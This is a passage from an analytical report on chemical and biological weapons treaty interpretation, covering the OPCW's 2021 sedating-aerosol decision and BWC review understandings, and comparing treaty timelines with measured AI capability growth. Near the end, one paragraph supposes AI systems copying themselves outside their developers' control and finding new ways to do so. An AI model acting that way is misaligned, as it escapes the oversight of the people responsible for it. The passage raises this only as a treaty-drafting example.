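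Paragraph 2 does not address any other permitted purpose, such as medicine or research. The decision also does not cover CNS-acting chemicals delivered by injection or dart, or other kinds of toxic chemicals delivered as aerosols. The Conference did not adopt the narrow reading of Article II(9)(d), under which police may use only riot control agents.

This gap worried the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had worked on the problem for longer than the sponsors. It welcomed the draft but warned that nobody should take the decision to mean that other toxic chemicals are "acceptable as weapons in law enforcement" (quoted in Jakob, *Chemical arms control and disarmament*). The risk is real because lawyers often infer from a specific prohibition that anything it omits is allowed. That inference would be weak here because the Conference did not consider the other cases and Article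 II still applies to them. It would have been safer for the decision to say that it did not affect those cases.

Paragraph 4 covers munitions and devices designed to cause death or other harm by releasing toxic chemicals, including CNS-acting aerosols. At the Council's March 2021 session, Russia's ambassador argued that this would include hospital equipment for giving patients painkillers before an operation (Shulgin 2021, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*). The objection was weak, because such equipment is not designed to cause harm, but the sponsors still changed the wording afterwards. The Council's recommendation, which the OPCW published under the same title, had referred only to "toxic chemicals". The final version refers to those specified in Article II(1)(a), which excludes chemicals held for permitted purposes. Paragraph 5 only takes note of a report on the decision's costs.

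### An understanding tied to the state of science

In paragraph 3, which is more unusual, the Conference notes that the understanding is "based upon the current state of scientific and technological progress". It therefore asks the Director-General to have the Scientific Advisory Board keep reviewing the subject and report on it at least for every review conference.

The 2021 decision could apply the science of its day to a text from the 1990s because it combines a reading of the convention with a judgement about facts. Under that reading, a chemical that police cannot use without a serious risk of killing people does not fit the purpose of law enforcement. The factual judgement is that CNS-acting aerosols are chemicals of this kind, and only this judgement can become outdated. If a company developed a sedative with an extremely wide margin between the sedating dose and the lethal dose, the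 reading could stay the same while its application to that sedative changed.

But the clause does not make the understanding expire. Only the Conference can replace its own decision, so a government cannot release itself from the understanding by announcing that the science has changed. The board can only report such a change. The arrangement resembles the US–Soviet definition of 1978, in which the parties agreed to discuss interceptors that needed no ABM radar if anyone developed them. The OPCW version is better in one respect, because it assigns a standing group of scientists to look for changes instead of relying on a rival government to complain.

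Paragraph 3 also has a drawback, because a state that wants such weapons can present its research as a search for a safe sedative, and the paragraph gives it a reason to think that success would reopen the question. But without the clause, opponents could have said that the Conference was permanently settling a scientific claim by vote, which would have been harder to defend.

### The votes

The Council's report, published by the OPCW (2021), and the Conference's report, published by the OPCW (2021), list how each member voted.

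| Vote in 2021 | For | Against | Abstained | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council: Russian motion to postpone, March | 5 | 27 | 9 | 28 of 41 members |
| Council: recommend the decision, March | 28 | 3 | 10 | 28 of 41 members |
| Conference: adopt the decision, December | 85 | 10 | 33 | 64 of the 95 voting for or against |

The Council's recommendation passed with exactly the 28 votes it needed, including one from Senegal, which had abstained on the Russian motion. The Philippines co-sponsored the recommendation but abstained, then voted in favour at the Conference nine months later.

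At the Conference, Switzerland regretted that consensus did not seem possible and asked for a roll-call vote. The 85 votes in favour were 89% of those cast for or against, well above the required two-thirds. If abstentions had counted, the 85 votes would have been 66.4% of 128, and the decision would have failed by one vote.

Another 65 members did not vote at all, so the states in favour made up only 44% of the membership. The absent states included Haiti, Niue, Timor-Leste and Vanuatu, which had co-sponsored the decision. Syria could not vote because the Conference had suspended its rights in April 2021 over gaps in its declaration of chemical weapons.

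### The case for calling it an amendment

Iran's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021) gives the opponents' fullest legal argument. The four delegations argued that the convention lets each government choose its own methods of law enforcement, as long as the types and quantities of chemicals are consistent with that purpose. They said the Conference had exceeded its powers by taking away this right, which only an amendment under Article XV could do, so its decision could not affect anyone's legal rights or obligations.

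The vote was 85 in favour and 10 against, but an amendment needs 97 in favour and none against. The sponsors therefore had a strong incentive to call their text an understanding, and the opponents had an equally strong incentive to call it an amendment, so neither label proves much.

Russia added practical objections. Shulgin told the Council that members would have to change their laws and export controls, and that nobody could say which chemicals the text covered. He called the draft "a pig in a poke". After the vote, he put the number of such chemicals at about 10,000, according to TASS. Russia also argued in its paper that almost any chemical that affects the body involves the central nervous system in some way, and that police already use CS as an aerosol.

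Shulgin objected that CNS-acting chemicals fit none of the convention's categories of chemical weapon, whereas agents such as sarin and soman appear by name. By that reasoning, the poison used in Salisbury in 2018 would not have been a chemical weapon, because the convention did not name it at the time. In its own paper, the Russian Federation says that incapacitating chemicals are toxic chemicals that fall under the definition of chemical weapons, and it criticises Western research on that basis. It also describes Germany and Switzerland as a "positive example" for restricting their police to riot control agents, which is a stricter rule than the one Russia opposed.

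Iran (2021) made a better argument about evidence. It conceded that fentanyls can have a low safety margin as aerosols, but denied that this was true of all CNS-acting chemicals. It cited flunitrazepam, a sedative it said was less toxic than the tear gas CS. The Scientific Advisory Board had written that CNS-acting chemicals "can" have a very low safety margin, but the Conference ruled out aerosolised use of the whole class.

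The sponsors' best answer is that much of the danger comes from the method of delivery. An aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently, and police need it to work fast. A dose that quickly sedates the most resistant person in the room is therefore likely to be too much for someone else. This applies to most sedatives, though not equally. A decision limited to fentanyls would have matched the evidence more closely, but it would also have encouraged governments to switch to another family of drugs.

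### The sponsors' reply

Switzerland formally replied that the decision "does not create new legal obligations" and does not restrict research, medicine or pharmaceuticals (Walker-Nederkoorn, 2021, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn*). A South Korean delegate also said that the decision created no obligations and identified a "common understanding", according to a summary of the session (Quinn, 2021, *OPCW*).

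Governments described the result to the public in stronger terms. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) announced that members had voted for such use to "be forbidden". According to Lokmat Times (2021), the US State Department said countries could no longer hide offensive work "under the guise" of law enforcement.

These statements are consistent with the Swiss position at the OPCW only if the convention had already forbidden the practice. The sponsors believed it had, though they admitted, in effect, that many governments had not known this or had not agreed. A government that had considered sedating aerosols lawful would have to give up an option, which would feel like a new obligation. Any interpretation that rejects what a party thought it could do has the same effect on that party.

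Some governments objected to holding a vote more than to the content. Pakistan had supported the initiative since 2008 but abstained in the Council. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shujjat Ali Rathore* (2021), it called it "a bizarre contradiction" to vote on a text whose title described it as an understanding. Pakistan had earlier cited the unanimous addition of the Novichok agents in 2019 as a model. Jakob reports that other abstaining states also disliked the process rather than the substance.

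Another round of talks probably would not have produced consensus. In 2019 Russia had its own proposal to trade for the Western one, but in 2021 it had nothing comparable to gain, and its embassy in Washington told journalists that it would "categorically oppose" the step, according to TASS. Russia did have a fair complaint about timing, since the final Council draft arrived on the evening of 9 March, two days before the vote. But the Council then had nine more months of discussion before the Conference met. Those discussions produced a clearer paragraph 4 and more sponsors, but did not win over any of the three governments that had voted no.

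### Applying the four questions

The four questions drawn from the International Law Commission's work help to separate whether the decision has the content of an interpretation from whether all the parties agreed to it. The delegations treated these two issues as one.

The sponsors have the stronger case on content. The decision settles a specific point about one term, "law enforcement", although the limits of "CNS-acting" remain vague. The title, the preamble and the sponsors' statements all show an intention to interpret. Article II allows this reading because it already requires the types and quantities of chemicals to fit the purpose. The Conference chose a meaning the words allow, though one can reasonably doubt that every possible sedative aerosol fails that requirement. Some results, such as banning CNS-acting chemicals in hospitals, would have required an amendment.

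The decision does not meet the requirement that the parties agree, because ten states voted against it and Russia and Iran explicitly dissociated themselves from it. The Russian Federation's paper had argued that an "understanding" must come from rules already in the treaty and must rest on consensus. The consensus condition is close to the law on subsequent agreements. But Russia was wrong to treat the lack of consensus as proof that the text was an amendment, because a majority can interpret a treaty correctly even if it cannot impose its interpretation on the other states.

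The remaining possibility is that OPCW members gave the Conference this power when they joined. The decision relies on Article VIII(19), which lets the Conference take decisions on any question related to the convention that the Council brings to it. This provision supports the Conference's right to adopt the text, and the Conference had already adopted an understanding of "captive use" in 2004. But Article VIII does not expressly make a two-thirds majority's reading of Article II binding on the minority, whereas the simplified procedure for changing the schedules states how a change takes effect for all members.

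### What follows for the states that voted no

Paragraph 1 probably does not bind China, Iran and Russia as an authoritative reading, but Article II still binds them, including its requirement about types and quantities. If one of them repeated the Moscow operation, an accuser could argue from the text and the medical evidence that the state had used a chemical weapon. The accuser could also cite the decision as supplementary evidence of what Article II means, much as Judge ad hoc Charlesworth allowed some weight to majority resolutions in the whaling case. The decision would carry more weight than the whaling resolution that passed by 30 votes to 27, because 85 states supported it and a scientific board had examined the facts.

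By dissociating themselves, Russia and Iran made it hard for anyone to claim later that they had accepted the reading by silence. Iran had said it would do this before the Council voted. The 85 states that voted in favour publicly endorsed the reading, so they would find it difficult to claim in good faith that their own police may use such aerosols. The abstaining states fall in between, and what they said when explaining their votes matters more than the abstention itself.

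Politically, the vote could still matter a great deal to the minority. Two-thirds of the members voting can impose consequences for non-compliance, as they did when they suspended Syria. The same majority could judge an accused state by its own reading of "law enforcement", even if that state never accepted the reading. The state could call the judgement unlawful but might still lose its vote at the OPCW.

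### Since the vote

The advisory board's update was first due at the May 2023 review conference. The conference ended without an agreed final document, so the members did not jointly reaffirm or revise the understanding there.

The vote did not settle the wider question of whether Article II(9)(d) lets police use toxic chemicals other than riot control agents. A statement published by the OPCW (2024) still described "differing interpretations" among members. In November 2025 Russia again asked for a formal list of 17 riot control agents, according to TASS's *Russia calls on OPCW to create formal list of riot control agents*. Such a list would make it easier to tell whether a given chemical is a riot control agent, but it would not establish whether police may use chemicals that are not on it.

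Members also continued to disagree about voting. At the same session, a senior Chinese official complained that politicisation and division were challenging the OPCW's tradition of consensus (CGTN, 2025). The 2021 decision was only one cause of the dispute, as members had also voted on investigating chemical attacks, Syria's rights and the budget.

A much larger dispute concerns CS, an ordinary riot control agent. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* says that Ukraine has reported more than 11,000 uses of toxic chemicals by Russia since 2022, and that the OPCW's Secretariat has confirmed CS in samples from several incidents. The 2021 decision does not apply to CS. The relevant rule is the convention's separate ban on using riot control agents as a method of warfare, and the dispute is about what happened and who was responsible.

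## What have the Biological Weapons Convention reviews added?

Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) defines the weapons it bans by their purpose, but it has no organisation to apply the definition. It has no inspectors, no executive council and no standing board of scientists like the one that advises the OPCW. Its 189 parties (as of 2025) share a secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, with four full-time staff. The treaty entered into force in 1975, and since 1980 the parties have held a review conference about every five years, where they agree on what its terms mean.

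A successful review conference goes through the treaty article by article and adopts a final declaration by consensus. The interpretations in these declarations, which diplomats call "additional understandings", have not changed the treaty's text. The International Law Commission treats them as a leading example of subsequent agreement.

### What Article I came to cover

Article I bans parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production", if their types and quantities have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example with vaccines. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. It does not list specific agents or quantities.

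Governments could reasonably have disagreed about several points in this wording. The table shows the later wording that addressed each point. The Fourth BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) contains the 1996 wording, and the Seventh BWC Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reprints the 2006 declaration.

| Doubt about the ban | Words that address it | Declaration |
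|---|---|---|
| Does it cover organisms made or modified in a laboratory? | "naturally or artificially created or altered" | 1996, with earlier versions in 1986 and 1991 |
| Does it cover parts of an organism? | "as well as their components" | 1996 |
| Does it cover diseases of crops and livestock? | "harmful to plants and animals, as well as humans" | 1996, with an earlier version in 1991 |
| Does it cover use? | "effectively a violation of Article I" | 1996 |
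| Does it cover advances from outside biology? | "in other fields of science relevant to the Convention" | 2006 |

The first doubt arises partly because the treaty puts "whatever their origin or method of production" after "toxins", and the comma after "agents" allows a reader to apply the phrase to toxins alone. On that reading, the treaty would clearly cover a toxin made by chemists, but less clearly a bacterium redesigned by geneticists. The declarations apply the phrase to both agents and toxins. *Background Information Document Showing the Additional Understandings and Agreements* (2006), written by the UN secretariat for the Sixth BWC Review Conference, traces this understanding from 1996 back to the conferences of 1991 and 1986. The parties therefore settled the point long before anyone could build a virus from its published genetic sequence.

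The understanding about components matters because a stretch of genetic material is not itself an organism. Article I also does not say whom or what an agent must harm. Without the understanding about plants and animals, a government that bred a wheat fungus to ruin a neighbour's harvest could have argued that the convention banned only weapons against people.

In 2006 the parties also declared their determination to condemn hostile use "by anyone at any time". This did not extend Article I further, because the article binds only states. The treaty covers terrorists indirectly, through Article IV, which requires states to prevent prohibited activities on their territory, and Article III, which bans them from helping others to acquire weapons. The 1996 conference read Article III as covering "any recipient whatsoever", including subnational groups.

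### Use, which Article I does not mention

Article I does not list "use" among the things it forbids. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned germ warfare, and some delegations in 1996 thought the BWC's negotiators had seen no need to repeat the ban. But some states had joined the protocol with reservations that kept a right to retaliate in kind. One delegation argued that these reservations might explain why the negotiators had left use out, which cast doubt on whether the BWC banned use at all.

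At the 1996 conference, Iran proposed adding use to the prohibitions in the convention's title and Article I. According to the Fourth BWC Review Conference's *Agenda Item 10*, a summary of the debate, every party that spoke condemned the use of biological weapons, so they disagreed only about how to address it. Several delegations wanted the ban made explicit and pointed out that the treaty provides for amendments. One view was that governments should not find such a simple change hard to accept.

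Others thought an amendment would be dangerous. Changing one article might encourage proposals to change others, some of which could weaken the treaty. Governments would also have to ratify the amendment and pass new laws. The most serious objection was that states that did not ratify would appear to condone the use of germ weapons, although nobody had thought they did before the amendment. As NTI explains, an amendment to the BWC takes effect once a majority of the parties have accepted it, and only for those that have. With 189 parties, 95 acceptances would be enough, and the other 94 states could remain under the old text.

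Many delegations preferred to state the ban on use in the final declaration, and South Africa offered wording. The conference declared that any use inconsistent with peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I". The word "effectively" suggests that the drafters knew Article I was not worded quite this way. Their reasoning was still sound, because a state cannot attack with a germ without first developing, acquiring or retaining it, and once it intends to attack, it no longer holds the germ for a peaceful purpose.

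Of all the additional understandings, this one best shows how a reading can achieve what an amendment would, without the risks. It needed no ratification and left no group of states under an older text. Only a little over half of the parties attended the conference, but none of those present objected, and the 2006 conference reaffirmed the reading. In 1996 the parties also declared that reservations allowing retaliation, even conditional ones, were "totally incompatible" with the convention's ban, and repeated this in 2006. This went beyond interpreting the BWC, because the reservations were to a different treaty. Only the states that had made them could withdraw them, so the conference could only urge them to.

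### Where protection ends

The declarations deal mostly with what Article I covers. They give much less guidance on which purposes count as "protective", and a government hiding a weapons program would claim that its work was protective.

A defence laboratory might create a strain of anthrax that resists the standard vaccine to learn whether an enemy could do the same and whether a better vaccine would stop it. An attacker would want the same strain and need much the same equipment to make it. The amount produced is some evidence of its purpose, since a vaccine test takes very little and a weapon takes far more. But bacteria multiply, so a laboratory with a small stock and large fermenters could produce the rest later.

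The closest the parties have come to a specific rule is their 1996 declaration on open-air experiments. It says that releasing harmful pathogens or toxins into the open air is inconsistent with Article I if the agents "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A government that releases a germ to test its detectors can still claim such a justification, so the declaration serves as a warning about a suspicious activity but does not change the test of purpose.

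A few delegations at the same conference wanted Article I's terms defined or clarified. Others answered that its "descriptive, non-exhaustive approach" had served well. By then the parties were also negotiating, in the BWC Ad Hoc Group, a protocol that would have added verification to the convention. One proposal there described a biological weapon as a type of weapon "specifically designed" to cause disease, death or harm. It was in square brackets, which usually meant that delegations had not agreed on the text. Such a definition could be narrower than Article I, which covers a flask of plague bacteria that nobody can justify, whether or not anyone has designed a weapon to hold it.

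Without verification, states have little evidence to test another state's claim of peaceful purpose. The judges in the whaling case could compare Japan's stated aims with evidence about catches and published results, but nobody has the authority to collect similar evidence from a biodefence laboratory. The parties do ask one another for yearly reports on relevant facilities and activities, called confidence-building measures. In 2006 they noted that only a limited number of states submitted them, and reaffirmed that nobody may circulate a state's report further without its permission.

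### Two complaints, and no conclusion in either

Article V requires the parties to consult one another about problems in applying the convention. The review conferences of 1986 and 1991 turned this into a procedure under which a party can request a formal consultative meeting open to all the others. Governments have invoked it twice, both times after December 1996.

Cuba was the first, in 1997. It accused the United States of spreading *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, from an aircraft that crossed the island in October 1996. The American government said the pilot had only released smoke to make the aircraft visible to another plane. The understanding about plants and animals had evidently settled whether a crop pest could be a biological weapon, because the parties instead debated what had come out of the aircraft. They met in Geneva in August 1997. In December the British chairman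 reported that they had not been able to reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed.

Russia requested the second meeting in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It alleged that the United States and Ukraine were running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories, which both governments denied. Lentzos records in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* that Russia presented its questions in September, Ukraine and the United States responded, and the meeting ended without consensus on an outcome. Russia then complained to the UN Security Council under Article VI of the convention. Only Russia and China voted for its proposal for an investigation.

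Few governments found the Russian evidence persuasive, and the inconclusive outcome is no reason to suspect Ukraine or the United States. But the procedure could not clear them, because a consultative meeting has no investigators of its own and decides by consensus, so either the accuser or the accused can block a finding. A more exact definition of "protective" would not have removed these limits.

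### When a review conference cannot agree

Two of the nine review conferences so far have ended without a declaration. The immediate cause at the fifth, in 2001, was a dispute over the draft protocol. The United States had rejected the draft that summer, and on the last day of the conference it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. Delegates suspended the conference for a year. When they resumed in 2002, they agreed on a programme of annual meetings but not on a review of the articles. The next declaration came in 2006, ten years after the previous one.

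At the ninth conference, in late 2022, the main committee went through the convention article by article in nearly a dozen meetings but could not reach consensus. The president presented a draft declaration at the last meeting, but that also failed. The final document has two parts instead of the usual three, covering the organisation of the conference and its decisions. The text normally opens with a general political statement, the Solemn Declaration. Lentzos quotes Richard Guthrie, a long-standing observer of these meetings, who thought its loss was perhaps more important than the loss of the article-by-article review.

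A failed review conference does not cancel earlier interpretations. The agreement about use that the parties recorded in 1996 stands unless they replace it, and they did not have to renew it in 2022. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) shows how drafters deal with a failed conference. One paragraph cites an understanding on trade in biological materials from the second, third, fourth, sixth, seventh and eighth conferences, skipping the fifth.

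The parties do lose the chance to add anything, as well as a regular occasion on which the governments present have to accept the existing readings or object publicly. After 2016, the earliest date for another declaration is 2027. If a state began to apply Article I more narrowly during those eleven years, the others could protest individually, but they would have no recent joint text to show that that state still shared their view.

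### The working group and its science mechanism

The 2022 review conference set up a working group, open to all parties, to find ways of strengthening the convention. The group's seven subjects include verification, scientific developments and the convention's institutions. It decides by consensus and is due to report to the tenth review conference in 2027.

The 2022 conference also asked the group to recommend a mechanism for reviewing science. Article XII already requires review conferences to take new science into account, but according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), many parties had come to see a brief look every five years as too little. They disagreed at first about whether to have a small expert committee or a body open to every state, but most now accept an open body that delegates some work to smaller panels. By August 2026 delegates had provisionally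 agreed that a Review Group would report to the parties each year and give every review conference a compilation covering five years. It could also have temporary groups study particular subjects. Experts would act as individuals, not as government representatives. The mechanism would only assess science and advise, so the parties would still have to decide what a new technique means for Article I.

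An earlier attempt to create the mechanism failed over the meaning of the working group's mandate. During 2024, support grew for a special conference in 2025 that would adopt both the science mechanism and one for international cooperation. Near the end of the December 2024 session, Russia put forward an interpretation of the mandate that the plan's supporters did not share, and the plan failed. Thirty-nine states set out their own interpretation in a working paper, but this did not save the plan because the special conference would also have needed consensus to adopt anything.

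Progress has been slow since then. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a Russian delegate called the discussion only a "first reading" of the text. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, firmly rejected the description. The secretariat calculated that delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report by the end of August, some of it only in informal talks. All of that agreement is provisional and lapses if delegates cannot agree on the whole report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) lists the hardest remaining subjects as the role of consensus in the new bodies, the powers of the annual meeting of parties, and economic sanctions. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026.

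At the August session, delegates also found an ambiguity in the parties' earlier decisions. The conferences of 2011 and 2016 had encouraged states to report on their peaceful cooperation "at least biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or once every two years. The texts in the other five official languages all meant every other year, and states had followed that practice, so the matter was settled quickly. This was probably easy mainly because no government had anything to gain from the other reading.

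Even if the parties accept everything in the 2025 draft, they will have no agreed way to test a claim of protective purpose for several more years. The draft recommends that another working group develop ways of verifying compliance, again by consensus, and report to the eleventh review conference, which Meyer expects in 2032.

### How well has the definition lasted?

The argument for Article I's broad definition is strong for new organisms. When Meyer opened the August 2026 session, he mentioned recent reports that scientists had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The 1996 understanding already covers such viruses as "artificially created" agents, so the parties do not need to amend anything. Members of the OPCW needed 600 days to list the Salisbury agents, and the list soon proved incomplete, whereas the BWC has no schedule to keep up to date.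 CBW Events also gives the convention much of the credit for biological weapons spreading less widely than many people feared, though the difficulty of using them probably helped too.

Critics can answer that the treaty came to cover synthetic biology only because its parties postponed the harder question of how to tell permitted work from prohibited work. As Article I covers more organisms, compliance depends more on what their owners intend. Biological techniques have also spread into many industries, so many more people now have a legitimate reason to hold materials that could be used in a weapons programme. Delegates asked for clearer terms in 1996 but did not get them, and the later declarations do not specify how much defensive work is too much.

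This criticism is fair about purpose, but it sets too high a standard for a definition. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had continued an offensive germ weapons programme after joining the convention. Soviet delegates had accepted the declarations of 1980 and 1986 while the programme was running. No reading of "protective" would have permitted it. The Soviet government relied on secrecy rather than on an ambiguity in Article I, and other states lacked evidence of the programme.

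The parties could have had both a broad definition and a more practical set of rules, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its general-purpose criterion and its schedules. The draft protocol of the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1999) had a similar plan, with bracketed lists of agents and thresholds in its article on compliance measures, alongside a long section on declarations. If governments had adopted something like it, Article I could have stayed unchanged, and a laboratory working on vaccine-resistant anthrax might have had to report the work and answer questions about it.

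## How fast do these bodies work compared with AI progress?

At a single conference in 1996, the parties to the BWC raised and settled the question of whether it banned the use of biological weapons. OPCW members took more than thirteen years to adopt an interpretation on sedating aerosols, and had to do so by vote. An AI commission that took as long might define a term after developers had moved on to very different systems. How serious this problem is depends on what caused the delays and on how a treaty defines what it bans.

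In recent measurements, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete doubles about every four months. The last column of the table shows how many times that length would double in the time each question took.

| Question | Formally raised | Decided | In effect | Months to decision | Four-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the BWC ban the use of germ weapons? | Late 1996 | Late 1996, at the same conference | On adoption | Under 1 | Under 0.3 |
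| Do Soviet tanks in naval units count under the CFE Treaty? | 19 November 1990 | 14 June 1991 | Treaty in force November 1992 | 7 | 1.8 |
| Should Novichok agents go on the strictest chemical schedule? | 16 October 2018 | 27 November 2019 | 7 June 2020 | 13 | 3.3 |
| Which theatre missile defences does the ABM Treaty allow? | November 1993 | 26 September 1997 | Never | 46 | 11.5 |
| What does "tested in an ABM mode" mean? | 7 April 1972 | 1 November 1978 | 1 November 1978 | 79 | 19.8 |
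| How dilute must a Schedule 2A chemical be to go unreported? | April 1997 | 2 December 2009 | No fixed date | 151 | 37.8 |
| May police use sedating aerosols? | April 2008 | December 2021 | December 2021 | 164 | 41 |

Each count starts on the earliest date when the question was officially before the parties, either because a government raised it or because it arose from the treaty itself. The count for the CFE dispute starts on the day of signature, because the disputed Soviet data arrived with it. The count for the dilute chemicals starts in the month the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, when its guidelines had not yet been written.

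Other starting points are just as defensible, and some would change the results greatly. The definition of "tested in an ABM mode" took 79 months from the American statement of 1972, but only 12 from the treaty review of November 1977. The decision on aerosols took 26 months from the first draft. Counted from the Salisbury attack, the Novichok listing took longer, at almost 21 months. The secrecy of some bodies also makes their work harder to date. In 1986 a British minister could tell Parliament only that the US–Soviet commission's proceedings were confidential and that Britain took no part in them, according to Hansard (1986). The table omits the commission's 1985 addition on air defence radars because its starting date is hard to establish.

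The table over-represents settled cases, because a dispute's length can be measured only once it ends. Russia publicly questioned the American conversion of launchers and bombers on 5 February 2018, and the question was still unanswered when New START expired exactly eight years later. That is 96 months, or 24 doublings, and the count ends there only because the treaty expired. The typical wait for an important question is therefore probably longer than the times in the table. The table also omits some very quick clarifications, such as the New START rule on when an inspection team has arrived, but these were quick largely because little depended on them.

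### How fast AI has been changing

The four-month figure comes from work by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its researchers give a model many software tasks and record how long skilled people need for each one. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of the later Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes.

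The measured speed of growth depends on the start date and the set of tasks. METR found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. On METR's previous set of tasks, the figure since 2024 was 109 days. Later readings fall between 89 and 196 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives four months.

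The tests used to measure AI progress have quickly become too easy. METR published its first set of tasks in March 2025. In January 2026 it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Five weeks later Ajeya Cotra of METR described the benchmark as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a time horizon of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026, and warned in the title that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Each version of the test lasted about ten months before METR had to extend it.

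There is good reason to doubt that these figures describe AI progress in general. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because a computer can check the answers. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement, and the results were much weaker. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

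The sharpest criticism of METR's chart is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares it with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, models could handle research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam adjusted the figure upwards, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from the benchmarks were 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure. Naam also argues that the length of real work tasks models can handle is growing much more slowly than the chart implies.

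The companies' own data still show rapid change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to serve models to users. But the overall rate doubled in seven months, about as long as the 22 CFE signatories took to deal with the Soviet naval tanks.

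Progress may also be speeding up. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR researchers reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot judge this properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

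### What a doubling measures

This section uses four-month doublings to compare treaty time with AI time, not to forecast AI progress. The decision on aerosols took as long as 41 doublings. Doubling a twelve-hour task horizon that many times would give the meaningless prediction that AI systems will complete tasks lasting three billion years.

Even over short periods, equal numbers of doublings may represent very different amounts of progress. AI time horizons doubled 3.3 times during the Novichok listing, roughly a tenfold increase. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks lasting two to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

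The choice of doubling time matters less for the main comparison. The CFE dispute lasted 207 days, long enough for about one doubling at METR's slowest rate and 2.3 at its fastest. The talks on missile defences lasted long enough for about seven doublings at the slowest rate and 16 at the fastest. At any of these rates, AI would change greatly while a commission spent four years on a technical term.

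### Where the time went

The parties in these cases spent most of the time disagreeing, so the delays don't show that treaty procedures are too slow for AI. The CFE signatories had a body that met almost continuously in the winter of 1990–91. American and Soviet officials also met in Houston in December and in Brussels in January, but the Soviet military leaders would not give way, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Over my dead body!* Once Washington and Moscow reached a deal on 1 June, the signatories adopted it in 13 days, about 6% of the total time.

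The US–Soviet Standing Consultative Commission could work quickly too. It reviewed the entire ABM Treaty in a special session from 4 to 21 November 1977, according to its communiqué. The two governments then took almost another year to agree on what a few of the treaty's provisions meant. The commission completed the last text on theatre missile defences five months after the two presidents settled the main points.

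The dilute chemicals are a less obvious example because the question looks technical. But most of the delay came after the scientists had given their advice, while members weighed the burden on industry, and faster meetings would not have settled how much burden was acceptable.

Procedural delays mattered most for the Novichok agents. The fixed periods for changing a schedule of chemicals normally add up to at least nine months, or more than two doublings, not counting the wait for the annual Conference. An AI agreement that copied this timetable would be slow to change even when everyone agreed.

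Disagreement and procedure are also harder to separate than these examples suggest, because the decision rule determines how long one government can hold up the others. If the OPCW had needed consensus on sedating aerosols, it would probably still not have reached a decision. Because it voted instead, its interpretation may not bind the minority.

A government that benefits from an unclear rule also has a reason to prolong talks about clarifying it. This incentive could be stronger for AI, because a company whose conduct is in dispute might release several new models before the talks ended.

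### Numbers age faster than purposes

How often a commission must make decisions depends on how the drafters wrote the ban. A new weapon can make a list out of date but still fall under a definition based on purpose, as the Novichok agents did.

An AI rule could be similarly durable, because advances in capability do not necessarily make its wording less clear. For example, a ban on systems copying themselves to computers outside their developers' control would apply equally to a model with a one-hour time horizon and one with a hundred-hour horizon. Better models might find new ways of copying themselves, but the parties would have to interpret the ban only if a new method made it unclear what "control" meant.

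Numerical thresholds are far more vulnerable to rapid progress. In the 1997 texts on missile defences, the negotiators could use a target speed of 5 kilometres per second because strategic missiles flew at 7 or more, and that was unlikely to change. AI capabilities have no comparable fixed point. On 14 January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest measured horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March, with the latest model at around twelve hours, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. A limit set in January to catch only exceptional systems might have covered ordinary ones by the time governments ratified it.

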